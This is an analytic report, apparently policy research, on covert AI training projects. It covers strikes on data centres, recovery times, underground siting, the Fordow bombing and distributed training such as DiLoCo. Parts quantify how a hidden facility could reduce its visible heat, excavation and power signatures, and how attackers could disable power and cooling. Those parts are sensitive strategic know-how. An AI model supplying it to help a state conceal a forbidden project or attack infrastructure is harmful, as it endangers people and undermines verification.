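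The length of the outage is the hardest part of the case to interpret. AWS was repairing buildings during a war, while the region was under repeated attack. The Strait of Hormuz was closed at the end of April, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Amazon could also serve its customers from other countries, so it had little reason to put repair crews in danger. A government that considered its AI project vital would presumably take more risks and spend more, and might get a similar site running much sooner.

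But the attack was also small compared with what a major power could do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. A state that wanted to destroy one particular facility could use heavier weapons and strike again when repairs began. The damage to a covert facility could therefore last less or more than six months.

### Why power and cooling are weak points

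Functional defeat means making a facility unusable by destroying something it depends on, such as its power or cooling. It matters for data centres because chips stop immediately when they lose electricity and soon after they lose cooling.

By a rough calculation, an operator whose cooling failed would probably have a few minutes before the chips overheated. A building of 2,000 square metres with a 5-metre ceiling holds about 12 tonnes of air, which takes about 12 megajoules to warm by 1 °C. Chips drawing 10 MW give off 10 megajoules of heat every second. If the air absorbed all of that heat, it would warm by about 0.8 °C per second, or 20 °C in less than half a minute. In practice it would warm more slowly, because the walls, racks and cooling fluid would absorb much of the heat. AI servers leave less time than ordinary ones because they are packed more densely. A rack of AI chips draws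 more than 100 kW, according to Vogt and Kollars.

Overheating normally interrupts the work without ruining the chips, because modern processors slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot. Data centres have batteries and backup generators, which keep a site running if only the grid connection fails. A large site's generators need daily fuel deliveries, which are manageable during a short blackout but hard to sustain for months, especially while an enemy is watching the roads.

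Large electrical equipment can take much longer to replace than a damaged wall. Manufacturers build big power transformers to order, and the typical wait in the United States was roughly two to three years in industry surveys from 2024 and 2025. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, similarly say that lead times for essential infrastructure run to years and that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. Chinese export restrictions have already delayed American data centre projects, according to an article in War on the Rocks. If China attacked an American facility, repairs might therefore have to wait for Chinese parts. China makes a large share of the world's transformers, so a Chinese project would be in a better position.

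These waits apply to a commercial buyer who joins the queue. A government could take a transformer from a factory or another data centre within weeks, if one with the right voltage and capacity were available. Temporary generators could also supply power. xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. A strike that destroyed a site's transformers could therefore delay it by much less than the three years a commercial buyer might wait for replacements.

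### What a strike leaves behind

An interrupted training run resumes from its latest saved copy, or checkpoint. A checkpoint typically takes up about 14 bytes per weight, because it stores the running averages used in training as well as the weights themselves. A trillion-weight model's checkpoint would take up about 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another city in just over three hours. If the facility had no outside connection, for secrecy, someone could carry the copy out on drives. With one copy a day, a strike would erase at most a day's work, or 1% of a 100-day run.

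The Gulf attacks partly support this. Most AWS customers in both regions had moved before the losses became permanent, many using backups. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and reported the next day that it had fully restored its services. The customers who lost their data had kept it in only one place. An AI project could make the same mistake, especially if its security officers forbade copies outside the building, but a project that expected an attack would be unlikely to do so.

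Careem also had somewhere to move its operations. To resume training from a checkpoint, a developer needs another cluster to load it on, and a smaller cluster takes longer to finish the run. Suppose a strike destroys a facility with 29,000 H100s on day 60 of a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A backup site with 10,000 H100s would need about 115 days to finish the remaining 40 days of work. The strike would delay the model by about 75 days, plus the time needed to restart.

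It is less clear how many chips would survive, and there seem to be no published figures on how AI chips withstand an attack on their building. The early count from Dubai suggests that an explosion in one part of a data centre can leave most racks untouched. But the later data losses suggest that fire, water or neglect can ruin equipment far from the blast. Surviving chips would also need testing before anyone relied on them, because a large training run stops whenever one of its chips fails.

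The code and the researchers' knowledge would usually survive a strike. Training needs technicians on site, but the people who design the model can work in another city. Once the run has finished, the final weights, at about 2 terabytes, would fit on a portable drive. Destroying the chips would still limit how many copies of the model the operator could run.

### How long would recovery take?

A project is back in operation when it has a suitable building, enough chips and enough power. The operator can work on all three at once, so the slowest determines the delay:

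recovery time = longest of (time to replace the site, time to replace the chips, time to restore the power)

The next table applies this to a project with 29,000 H100s. It assumes that a new building takes 24 months, converting an existing one takes 6 months and getting a new transformer takes 30 months. It also assumes that the operator can buy 2,000 chips a month on the black market, so replacing all of them would take about 15 months. These figures are illustrative, and a government with priority access to a chip factory could replace the chips much faster.

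| What is left after the strike | Site | Chips | Power | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second facility with chips installed | Ready | Ready | Ready | Days |
| Building and chips, plus a spare transformer | Ready | Ready | 2 months | 2 months |
| Building and chips, but no spare transformer | Ready | Ready | 30 months | 30 months |
| Chips only, with an empty factory that has enough power | 6 months | Ready | Ready | 6 months |
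| An empty factory that has enough power, but no chips | 6 months | 15 months | Ready | 15 months |
| Nothing | 24 months | 15 months | 30 months | 30 months |

On these assumptions, losing the power equipment alone can cause as long a delay as losing everything, but only if the chips stay where they are. The operator could cut the delay from 30 months to 6 by moving them to the empty factory. EnterpriseAM also mentions keeping spare parts on hand as a way to recover faster. A single spare transformer would shorten the delay by 28 months, as the second and third rows show.

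An attacker would probably keep watching the site after a strike. Trucks carrying thousands of chips to a new address would be a much better lead than any the attacker had before, just as Iraq's trucks helped inspectors confirm its uranium programme in 1991. The operator might have to choose between recovering quickly and keeping the new location secret. Each further strike would also force the operator to restart part of the recovery, as AWS found in Bahrain.

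The delay caused by a strike matters most if other states can use it. Six months might be enough to negotiate inspections or trace the remaining chips. If nothing else changes, the project finishes later, and its leaders may hide the next site more carefully, as Iraq's leaders did after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor.

### Can a data centre defend itself?

Most data centres have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which AP notes are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that stronger defences range from cheaper measures, such as jammers that throw drones off course and nets that catch them, to more expensive ones, such as interceptor missiles similar to Israel's Iron Dome or putting the whole data centre underground. Two Gulf AI companies, Humain and G42, have said they will strengthen their sites but have not explained how. Winter-Levy points out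 that each of these defences makes a data centre less profitable. Cost would matter much less to a government that considered the project essential to its security.

Air defences have to stop nearly every weapon. If they have a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one out of 20 will get through. At 99% the chance is still 18%. One drone may not disable a large site, but in Bahrain one that missed shut down a whole zone. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* says that drones let an attacker keep up the pressure fairly cheaply and save its best missiles for selected targets. On 21 November Bahraini state television said air defences had intercepted an Iranian attack, but the interior ministry then reported that the attack had set a civilian industrial facility on fire.

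Published work on defending data centres still mostly argues that someone should do it. Vogt and Kollars want military planners to treat data centres as key terrain, but they don't recommend particular weapons or say how many would be needed. The War on the Rocks article finds that no military doctrine treats data centres as terrain in their own right. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the US government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, which would bring federal help with security. According to an August 2026 commentary on Defense.info, companies make their sites more attractive targets when they run military and commercial work in the same building. The Revolutionary Guards gave this reason for attacking Bahrain, where they said AWS hosted American military work, and AWS declined to comment.

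Before the war, Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, visited data centres with former special forces operators, and concluded that American AI projects were highly vulnerable to sabotage. Their sources had relevant experience, but many are anonymous and the report is partly redacted, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. The Gulf strikes are better evidence for the general claim that a cheap attack can cause a long outage, because AWS itself reported the damage.

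A covert facility in China or the United States would have more protection than Amazon's sites had. Vogt and Kollars think a location inside either country offers some safety from all but the most aggressive attacks, since an attacker would have to strike the territory of a major power. Adding defences around the building would be risky, because foreign analysts who saw a missile battery next to an apparently ordinary warehouse would infer that the warehouse was important. Iraq may have left its Tarmiya plant unfenced for the same reason. An operator could instead put the chips on a military base that already had air defences, but foreign intelligence services would probably be watching the base.

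## Would putting the facility underground protect it?

Burying a data centre a hundred metres deep would protect its chips from nearly all conventional weapons, but it would be much less effective at hiding a large facility. The site would still need electricity, tunnels and a way to get rid of its heat, all of which reach the surface. An attacker who found them might be able to stop the computers without damaging the chips, though perhaps only until the operator made repairs.

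### Existing underground data centres

Companies already run data centres in old mines and bunkers, mostly for security and cheap cooling. Most are small by AI standards. Pionen, a former civil-defence bunker under about 30 metres of granite in Stockholm, has about 1,100 square metres of floor space. The converted army bunkers in the Swiss Alps mainly hold backups and archives, and probably draw a few megawatts at most. Iron Mountain's data centre in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, has a capacity of roughly 10–15 MW. Green Mountain's data centre in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, Norway, has roughly 25 MW.

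The Lefdal mine, also in Norway, is much larger. Its operator advertises room for about 200 MW in old olivine workings beside a fjord, although it has installed less so far. Colossus 2, with 946 MW of computing equipment, would not fit. But at 1.3 kW per chip, 200 MW could run about 150,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days. With the same performance per chip, a site the size of Green Mountain's could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 150 days.

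After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres, officials in the United Arab Emirates began revising the plan for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The officials are considering putting some data centres underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The Emirates are mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and north-east. The first gigawatt will probably stay above ground, with some added protection.

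None of this was settled by late October, according to EnterpriseAM. Cost is one obstacle. An ordinary AI data centre costs $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, and building underground adds to that. Most of the $50 billion goes on chips and other equipment that a surface site would need too, so a government might accept the extra cost more readily than a company would.

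### Getting 100 MW of heat out of the ground

A data centre that draws 100 MW produces almost 100 MW of heat, and the surrounding rock cannot absorb it for long. Heat spreads only about 3 metres into granite in 100 days, so the rock next to the halls would get hot while the rest of the mountain stayed cool. The operator has to carry the heat outside with water or air. The flow needed is:

flow = heat output ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

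A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules for each degree it warms, and a cubic metre of air only about 1.2 kilojoules. Evaporating the water removes much more heat, about 2.4 gigajoules per tonne.

| Method | Amount needed for 100 MW | What it leaves on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10 °C | 2.4 cubic metres a second | An intake, an outfall and warmer water |
| Air warmed by 15 °C | 5,500 cubic metres a second | Very large intake and exhaust openings |
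| Evaporating water | 3,600 tonnes a day | Cooling towers, a water supply and, in cold weather, visible vapour |

Air cooling is impractical at this size. If the air left at 5 metres a second, the exhaust openings would total 1,100 square metres, about as much as 18 two-lane road tunnels, and the intakes would need as much again. Blowing the air twice as fast would halve the openings but roughly quadruple the resistance the fans have to overcome. A water pipe about 1.2 metres across could carry the same heat. A large underground site would therefore almost certainly use water, and the heat would become visible wherever that water cooled down.

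Releasing 100 MW of heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm it by only 0.24 °C. A lake would show more warming, because the heat has to leave through its surface. At a typical heat loss of about 40 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, 100 MW would keep 2.5 square kilometres of water 1 °C warmer than normal. That area covers about 250 of Landsat's thermal pixels, whereas the roof of a 10 MW facility fills only a fifth of one. Water also has a high and nearly uniform emissivity, so analysts would not confuse the warming with a change of roofing material. They could still confuse it with a factory's discharge or a sunny, sheltered bay, and water released deep in a fjord might mix with colder water before it reached the surface.

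Evaporative cooling would be easier to see. Google's building in Omaha has seven cooling towers for about 210 MW, so a 100 MW site would need three or four of the same kind. The towers would not have to stand directly above the chips, so an analyst who found them might still not know where the chips were.

In the best locations, the facility's heat would hardly show. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts China's covert programme under a hydroelectric dam. A 1,000 MW dam with a 100-metre drop releases about 1,100 cubic metres of water a second. Adding 100 MW of heat would warm that flow by about 0.02 °C, far too little for a satellite to measure. But few places have that much water and electricity together, so searchers could list them.

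### Rubble, power lines and tunnels

Digging a new site would be conspicuous. At 2,000 square metres per 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility with 100,000 would need about 20,000 square metres. With 6-metre ceilings and an equal volume for tunnels and machinery, the builders would have to dig out 240,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so they would have to move 360,000 cubic metres of rubble. With trucks that carry 15 cubic metres, that would take 24,000 loads, or 33 a day for two years. Piled 10 metres high, the rubble would cover about five football pitches.

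American analysts studied this kind of evidence at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain. Dan Caine (2025), the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the work in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*. He said that an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists on buried targets, had watched Iran dig the plant out and had studied the geology, the discarded rock, the ventilation shafts and the equipment that went in. But the officer began in 2009 with intelligence on a specific site, so he was studying a known project rather than searching for an unknown one.

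Using an old mine would avoid most of this evidence, because the tunnels and waste heaps have been there for decades. The facility would still need new transformers and a heavy power line, unless the mine had been operating recently.

Seeing a tunnel also does not show what is inside it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes continuing construction at Pickaxe Mountain, near the Natanz enrichment site. Iran announced in 2020 that the new tunnels would hold a centrifuge assembly plant, but the institute thinks the halls are big enough for an enrichment plant too. Halls that size could presumably hold computers as well.

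In another case, Iran declared an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency also could not say whether the plant contained nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025 but cancelled when Israel attacked Iran that day, Iran International reports. Intelligence services may know more than the IAEA, but the agency did not know the plant's location even though Iran is one of the most closely watched countries in the world and Isfahan already had known nuclear sites.

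### What vibration and gravity can reveal

Fans, pumps and compressors shake the ground slightly, and computing equipment gives off electromagnetic radiation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider seismic monitoring especially useful for underground sites because it can detect activity hidden from cameras. The sensors have to be close to the facility, though, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. An operator may also be able to suppress the vibrations by mounting the machines on dampers. Blasting during construction would send stronger signals over longer distances, but quarries and road tunnels produce similar ones.

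Gravity measurements have a similar limitation. The 240,000 cubic metres of missing rock would have weighed about 650 million kilograms. If the halls were 100 metres down, gravity directly above them would be weaker by up to about 440 parts in a billion. A good portable instrument can measure differences of about 5 parts in a billion, so a surveyor walking over the site could probably detect the cavity. A kilometre away, the effect would be at most about 4 parts in a billion, and ordinary variations in the rock would mask it. Even a clear result would reveal only a cavity, which is expected at a mine.

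These methods would help most in an inspection. An inspector who could place sensors around a mine for a month might detect heavy machinery running deep inside it, but vibrations from a cooling pump would not show whether the chips it cooled were training a forbidden model.

### What the strike on Fordow achieved

The US attack on Fordow on 22 June 2025 is the best public evidence on whether conventional bombs can defeat a deeply buried facility. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) puts the plant about 300 feet (90 metres) underground. B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on it. Each weighs about 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and has a hard steel case to penetrate the ground before exploding. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*, American forces used 14 of these bombs on Iran that night, the first use of the type in combat.

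Caine said the planners aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, so the bombs did not have to break through 90 metres of rock. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days before the attack, and the first bombs removed the covers so that later ones could fall into the plant. Caine said that blast and pressure then tore through the open tunnels. He based the damage estimate mostly on computer modelling, and noted that judging the results was the job of the intelligence agencies, not the military.

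Fordow was too deep to attack directly, but its ventilation shafts made it vulnerable. Its centrifuges probably drew no more than a few megawatts. An air-cooled data centre of 100 MW would need far larger openings, though a water-cooled one could use much smaller ones.

American officials immediately disagreed about the results. Lopez (2025), in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site was 15 years in the making*, reports the Pentagon's position that the bombs destroyed the plant and set Iran's nuclear efforts back by years. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report suggested a delay of only months, but the agency called it preliminary, according to CBS News. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* adds that the agency had "low confidence" in its finding, and that former CIA director David Petraeus warned against reading too much into it.

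Some of this disagreement was about Iran's whole nuclear programme, which could recover even if Fordow did not. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, and might have moved it before the attack. The finished weights of an AI model would be much easier to move.

Decker Eveleth, a satellite-imagery specialist at the research organisation CNA, said that Fordow's centrifuge hall was too deep for satellite images to show the damage, according to The New Arab's *Did the US destroy Fordow or just delay Iran's nuclear programme?*. The images showed six holes where bombs seemed to have entered. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that Fordow had suffered "very significant damage", Iran International reports.

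Later evidence suggests the plant stayed out of use, whatever its condition. In November 2025, the institute found that satellite images showed little activity at Fordow and that the ventilation shafts had been filled in, according to The Yeshiva World's *Five Months After the 12-Day War*. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged nuclear facilities since June 2025.

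Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed nuclear sites since the attack. Later evidence is harder to interpret because attackers also hit nuclear sites after the second war began in February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran may also have left Fordow unrepaired because it expected the United States to bomb any repairs. The plant has apparently been idle for at least 16 months, but outsiders do not know whether its machinery is destroyed.

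The attackers also had a long time to prepare. Caine said the analysts had studied Fordow for more than 15 years and had realised during that time that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it. They then worked with industry to develop the GBU-57. The next attack on a buried site would not have to wait for that weapon, but planners would still need to learn where the shafts and halls were. A covert AI project that lasted two years would give them much less time to do this.

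### How deep weapons can reach

A bomb that goes straight down through rock is far less effective than one that enters an opening. The depth usually given for the GBU-57 is about 60 metres, but the type of ground is not specified, and hard rock would stop the bomb sooner. Only American bombers can carry it. A site 200 metres down with no exploitable shaft would be out of its reach.

*Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a US National Academies study requested by Congress, found that many of the most important deeply buried targets were beyond the reach of conventional penetrating weapons. Most lay less than 250 metres deep, although a few were at 500 to 700 metres in strong rock. The study came out before the heavier GBU-57 bomb entered service, but that bomb does not change the conclusion for targets at those depths.

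A nuclear weapon can destroy a buried target without reaching it, because the explosion sends a shock through the ground. The study found that a nuclear explosion a few metres underground produces the same shock at depth as a surface explosion 15 to 25 times as powerful. Most of this benefit comes within the first 3 metres. Even when exploded underground, a 300-kiloton weapon can reliably destroy targets only down to about 200 metres, and a 1-megaton weapon down to about 300 metres.

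These two results fit a simple rule, in which the depth grows with the cube root of the explosive power:

depth ≈ 300 metres × (power in megatons)^(1/3)

Destroying a target twice as deep takes a weapon eight times as powerful. By this rule, destroying one at 600 metres would take a weapon of about 8 megatons. Some mines are much deeper, but a facility in one would be harder to cool because the rock is hotter and the pipes would be longer.

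The study found that no penetrating weapon could go deep enough to contain the fallout from its explosion, and that casualties would be about the same as from a surface explosion of equal power. It estimated hundreds to hundreds of thousands of deaths and serious injuries in remote areas, and thousands to more than a million near cities. Even a government that was very afraid of AI would have trouble justifying such an attack on a site it had only probably identified.

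### Cutting off a buried facility

The alternative to destroying a buried site is functional defeat, which means disabling it by attacking its power supply, cooling or entrances. In the early 2000s, when the United States was debating whether to develop a new nuclear penetrator, critics argued that conventional attacks on these connections would often be enough. Supporters answered that an attacker might not find all of them and that the defender could repair the damage.

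A data centre is particularly vulnerable to functional defeat because it produces so much heat. An operator who lost outside cooling could send the heat into a reservoir of cold water, but absorbing 100 MW for a day would take about 206,000 cubic metres of water, warmed by 10 °C. That reservoir would need almost as much space as the whole excavation in the earlier example. In practice, the computers would have to stop within hours.

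Underground generators would not solve this problem. If they were 40% efficient, they would produce 150 MW of waste heat while supplying 100 MW of electricity, so the site would have to get rid of 250 MW of heat in total. The generators would also need fresh air and an exhaust. Enough diesel for 100 days would take up 60,000 cubic metres.

Power cuts did more harm to Iran's centrifuges than they would do to chips. A centrifuge spins extremely fast and can wreck itself if it suddenly loses power. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* discusses the underground halls at Natanz, where Israel cut off the electricity before dropping penetrating bombs. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell how much of the damage came from the bombs.

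Isfahan shows that a defender can begin to recover within months. American strikes destroyed tunnel entrances and ventilation systems there in June 2025. According to Iran International, Iran had partly reopened at least one entrance by September, although the enrichment plant that the institute believes is inside did not appear ready to operate. When Grossi said his agency had seen no repairs, he presumably was not counting the clearing of an entrance.

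An operator can also build spare connections. Suppose any one connection can keep the site running, and an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping the site is 81% if there are two connections and 66% if there are four. Each extra outfall or power line could also be visible in satellite images, so a covert facility would have to give up some secrecy for this protection.

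Repairs then force the attacker to keep coming back. If each strike stops the site completely until the operator fixes the damage, the share of time it can run is:

running time = 1 − (repair time ÷ time between strikes)

If repairs took 30 days and the attacker struck every 90 days, the site would run two-thirds of the time. A 100-day training run would take about 150 days, since the operator could resume from a saved copy after each interruption. To stop the run, the attacker would have to strike at least every 30 days for as long as the project lasted. Israel and the United States could strike Iran again after weakening its air defences, but keeping up such a campaign against a major power would mean fighting a long war.

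## Would spreading training over many sites defeat targeting?

Spreading a training run over many sites would make it much harder to stop by force but would not reliably keep it secret. An attacker would probably find some sites and miss most of the others. Slow connections between sites used to make this kind of training impractical. Engineers have largely solved that problem for models of up to about 70 billion weights, though nobody has publicly trained one of the very largest models over ordinary connections.

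### Why training normally happens in one place

Distributed training is difficult because chips normally combine their adjustments to the model after every batch, several times a second (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual methods assume delays of less than ten microseconds between chips and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, at least 500 times the delay those methods assume.

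The adjustments are also bulky, because there is one for every weight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of a model with 671 billion weights, trained over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

time per update = 2 × weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. At 32 bits per weight, each update takes about 8 days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

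An operator who can afford a much faster connection, and doesn't need to hide it, can avoid the problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design for a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process and the sites exchange their adjustments in a quarter of a second, so the run is at most 5% slower than at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres. But it would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, and workers would have to bury it along major highways. Each site would also draw at least 300 MW.

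Large AI companies are already starting to spread training over several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network includes earlier AI supercomputers.

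Companies that spread training over several sites do so to get more electricity than one place can supply, not to use smaller buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the Wisconsin site alone has 369 MW of computing equipment and 446,000 H100-equivalents. A covert project would need training methods that work with small sites and ordinary network connections.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

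DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each site work alone most of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
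4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

With M sites and H local steps per round, the average is:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − weights after H steps)

The update in the fourth step also carries over momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a better model than simply averaging the weights. Traffic falls by a factor of H, and the original experiments used up to 500 local steps with little loss of performance.

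The sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided most of its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent used 2 bits for its approximate value and 12 for its position. That averages about 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, or 146 times less. The sites saved what they had not sent and added most of it to the next round, so that small changes were eventually sent. They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent every step's changes in full.

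A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues then removed the need for the sites to keep pace with one another. A coordinating program waits briefly, then merges the changes it has received, giving more weight to those from sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue without it.

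That last feature was meant for broken hardware, but it would also help after an attack. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips with frequent failures. They found that eight separate groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can shrink and grow as chips fail and return. The failed chips in the simulation eventually came back into use, but a bombed site might not.

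### What distributed training costs

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so local training usually gives a slightly worse result for the same compute. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this on a small language model using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged adjustments every step, 35.4 when they exchanged every 128 steps, and 36.4 at every 512. With four machines, the 128-step version did slightly better than ordinary training, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

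The loss tends to grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute. If that pattern continues, matching the result from one site takes more compute by a factor of about:

extra compute = (number of sites)^0.195

This comes to about 1.6 for ten sites and 6 for 10,000.

Google's results look better than this. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion weights on eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the distributed method and 64.4% for the ordinary one. But benchmarks could easily miss a moderate loss of efficiency, since scores on one test varied by almost four points between ordinary runs that should have been equivalent. A factor of 1.6 for ten sites therefore seems a reasonable,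 slightly cautious assumption.

On that assumption, splitting a run across ten sites cuts the power each site needs by a factor of about 6, not 10. The table uses the same 100 days and 1.3 kW per chip as before.

| Size of the run if done at one site | Power at one site | Power at each of ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 38 MW | 6 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 190 MW | 30 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 380 MW | 59 MW |

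Only the smallest of these runs would have each site below 10 MW, the level at which data centres start to become hard to recognise in satellite images. The largest would need about 90 sites, which together would use about 2.4 times as much electricity as doing the same run at a single site.

### The largest runs so far

The next table covers four distributed runs whose developers have published results. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are estimates based on the number of weights and tokens.

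| Run | Weights | Compute | Locations | Connection | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips idle 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 at once | Internet, 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down | Chips idle 5.5% of the time |
| Google test (2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Almost none on benchmarks in related tests |
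| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors' machines | Internet | 37% less efficient than an H100 cluster |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. Its machines alternated between working alone for about 38 minutes and exchanging changes for about 8 minutes. Covenant-72B used heavier compression, which reduced the exchange to 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, even though the model was seven times larger.

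For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues instead cut the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so that even home computers could take part. Batches of text passed from one stage to the next over the internet. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, but training continued. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the exchanges, and it recovered once the system removed the failed machines.

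Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that small, scattered sites can train a useful model. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. The models also differed in data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much distributing the training affected the results. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far from the best model available by 2026. Consilience, another model trained over the internet, has 40 billion weights and scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

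These runs were all far smaller than the largest conventional ones. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the biggest internet-based runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4, and it doubts that such projects will catch up this decade. The projects depend on volunteers and small companies, which would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, which simulates proteins, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

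That argument is much less reassuring about governments, because a state that had diverted 50,000 chips would not need to recruit volunteers. The analysis of bandwidth is more relevant to a covert project, and Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to limit the size of distributed runs any time soon.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by practicing tasks, only adjusting the weights requires closely linked chips. Separate machines can generate the model's attempts at each task, even if their copies of the model are a few updates out of date.

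Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights, which it released as INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights. About 80% of the computing could therefore happen far from the main site.

The remote machines need to download new weights and send back text. A model with 32 billion weights is about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and takes less than 9 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. The text of a 10,000-word attempt is only about 60 kilobytes.

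Spreading training over many sites would weaken Scher and Thiergart's safeguard of giving groups of chips only slow outside connections. A data centre generating practice attempts for a model's training does almost the same work as one answering customers. Inspectors could look for frequent deliveries of new model weights, but they would need access to the site.

Reinforcement learning must start from an already trained model, so it doesn't remove the need for ordinary training. Prime Intellect also went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, its next, larger run, though an operator with no reason to hide may find one cluster easier to manage.

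### Ten hidden sites

Suppose a covert project has ten equal sites, and searchers have a 30% chance of finding each one before the run ends. If the searches are independent, the chance that they find none is:

0.7^10 = 2.8%

Searchers would therefore almost certainly discover the project, but they would find only three sites on average, which is too few to disarm it. Their chance of finding eight or more is about 0.2%.

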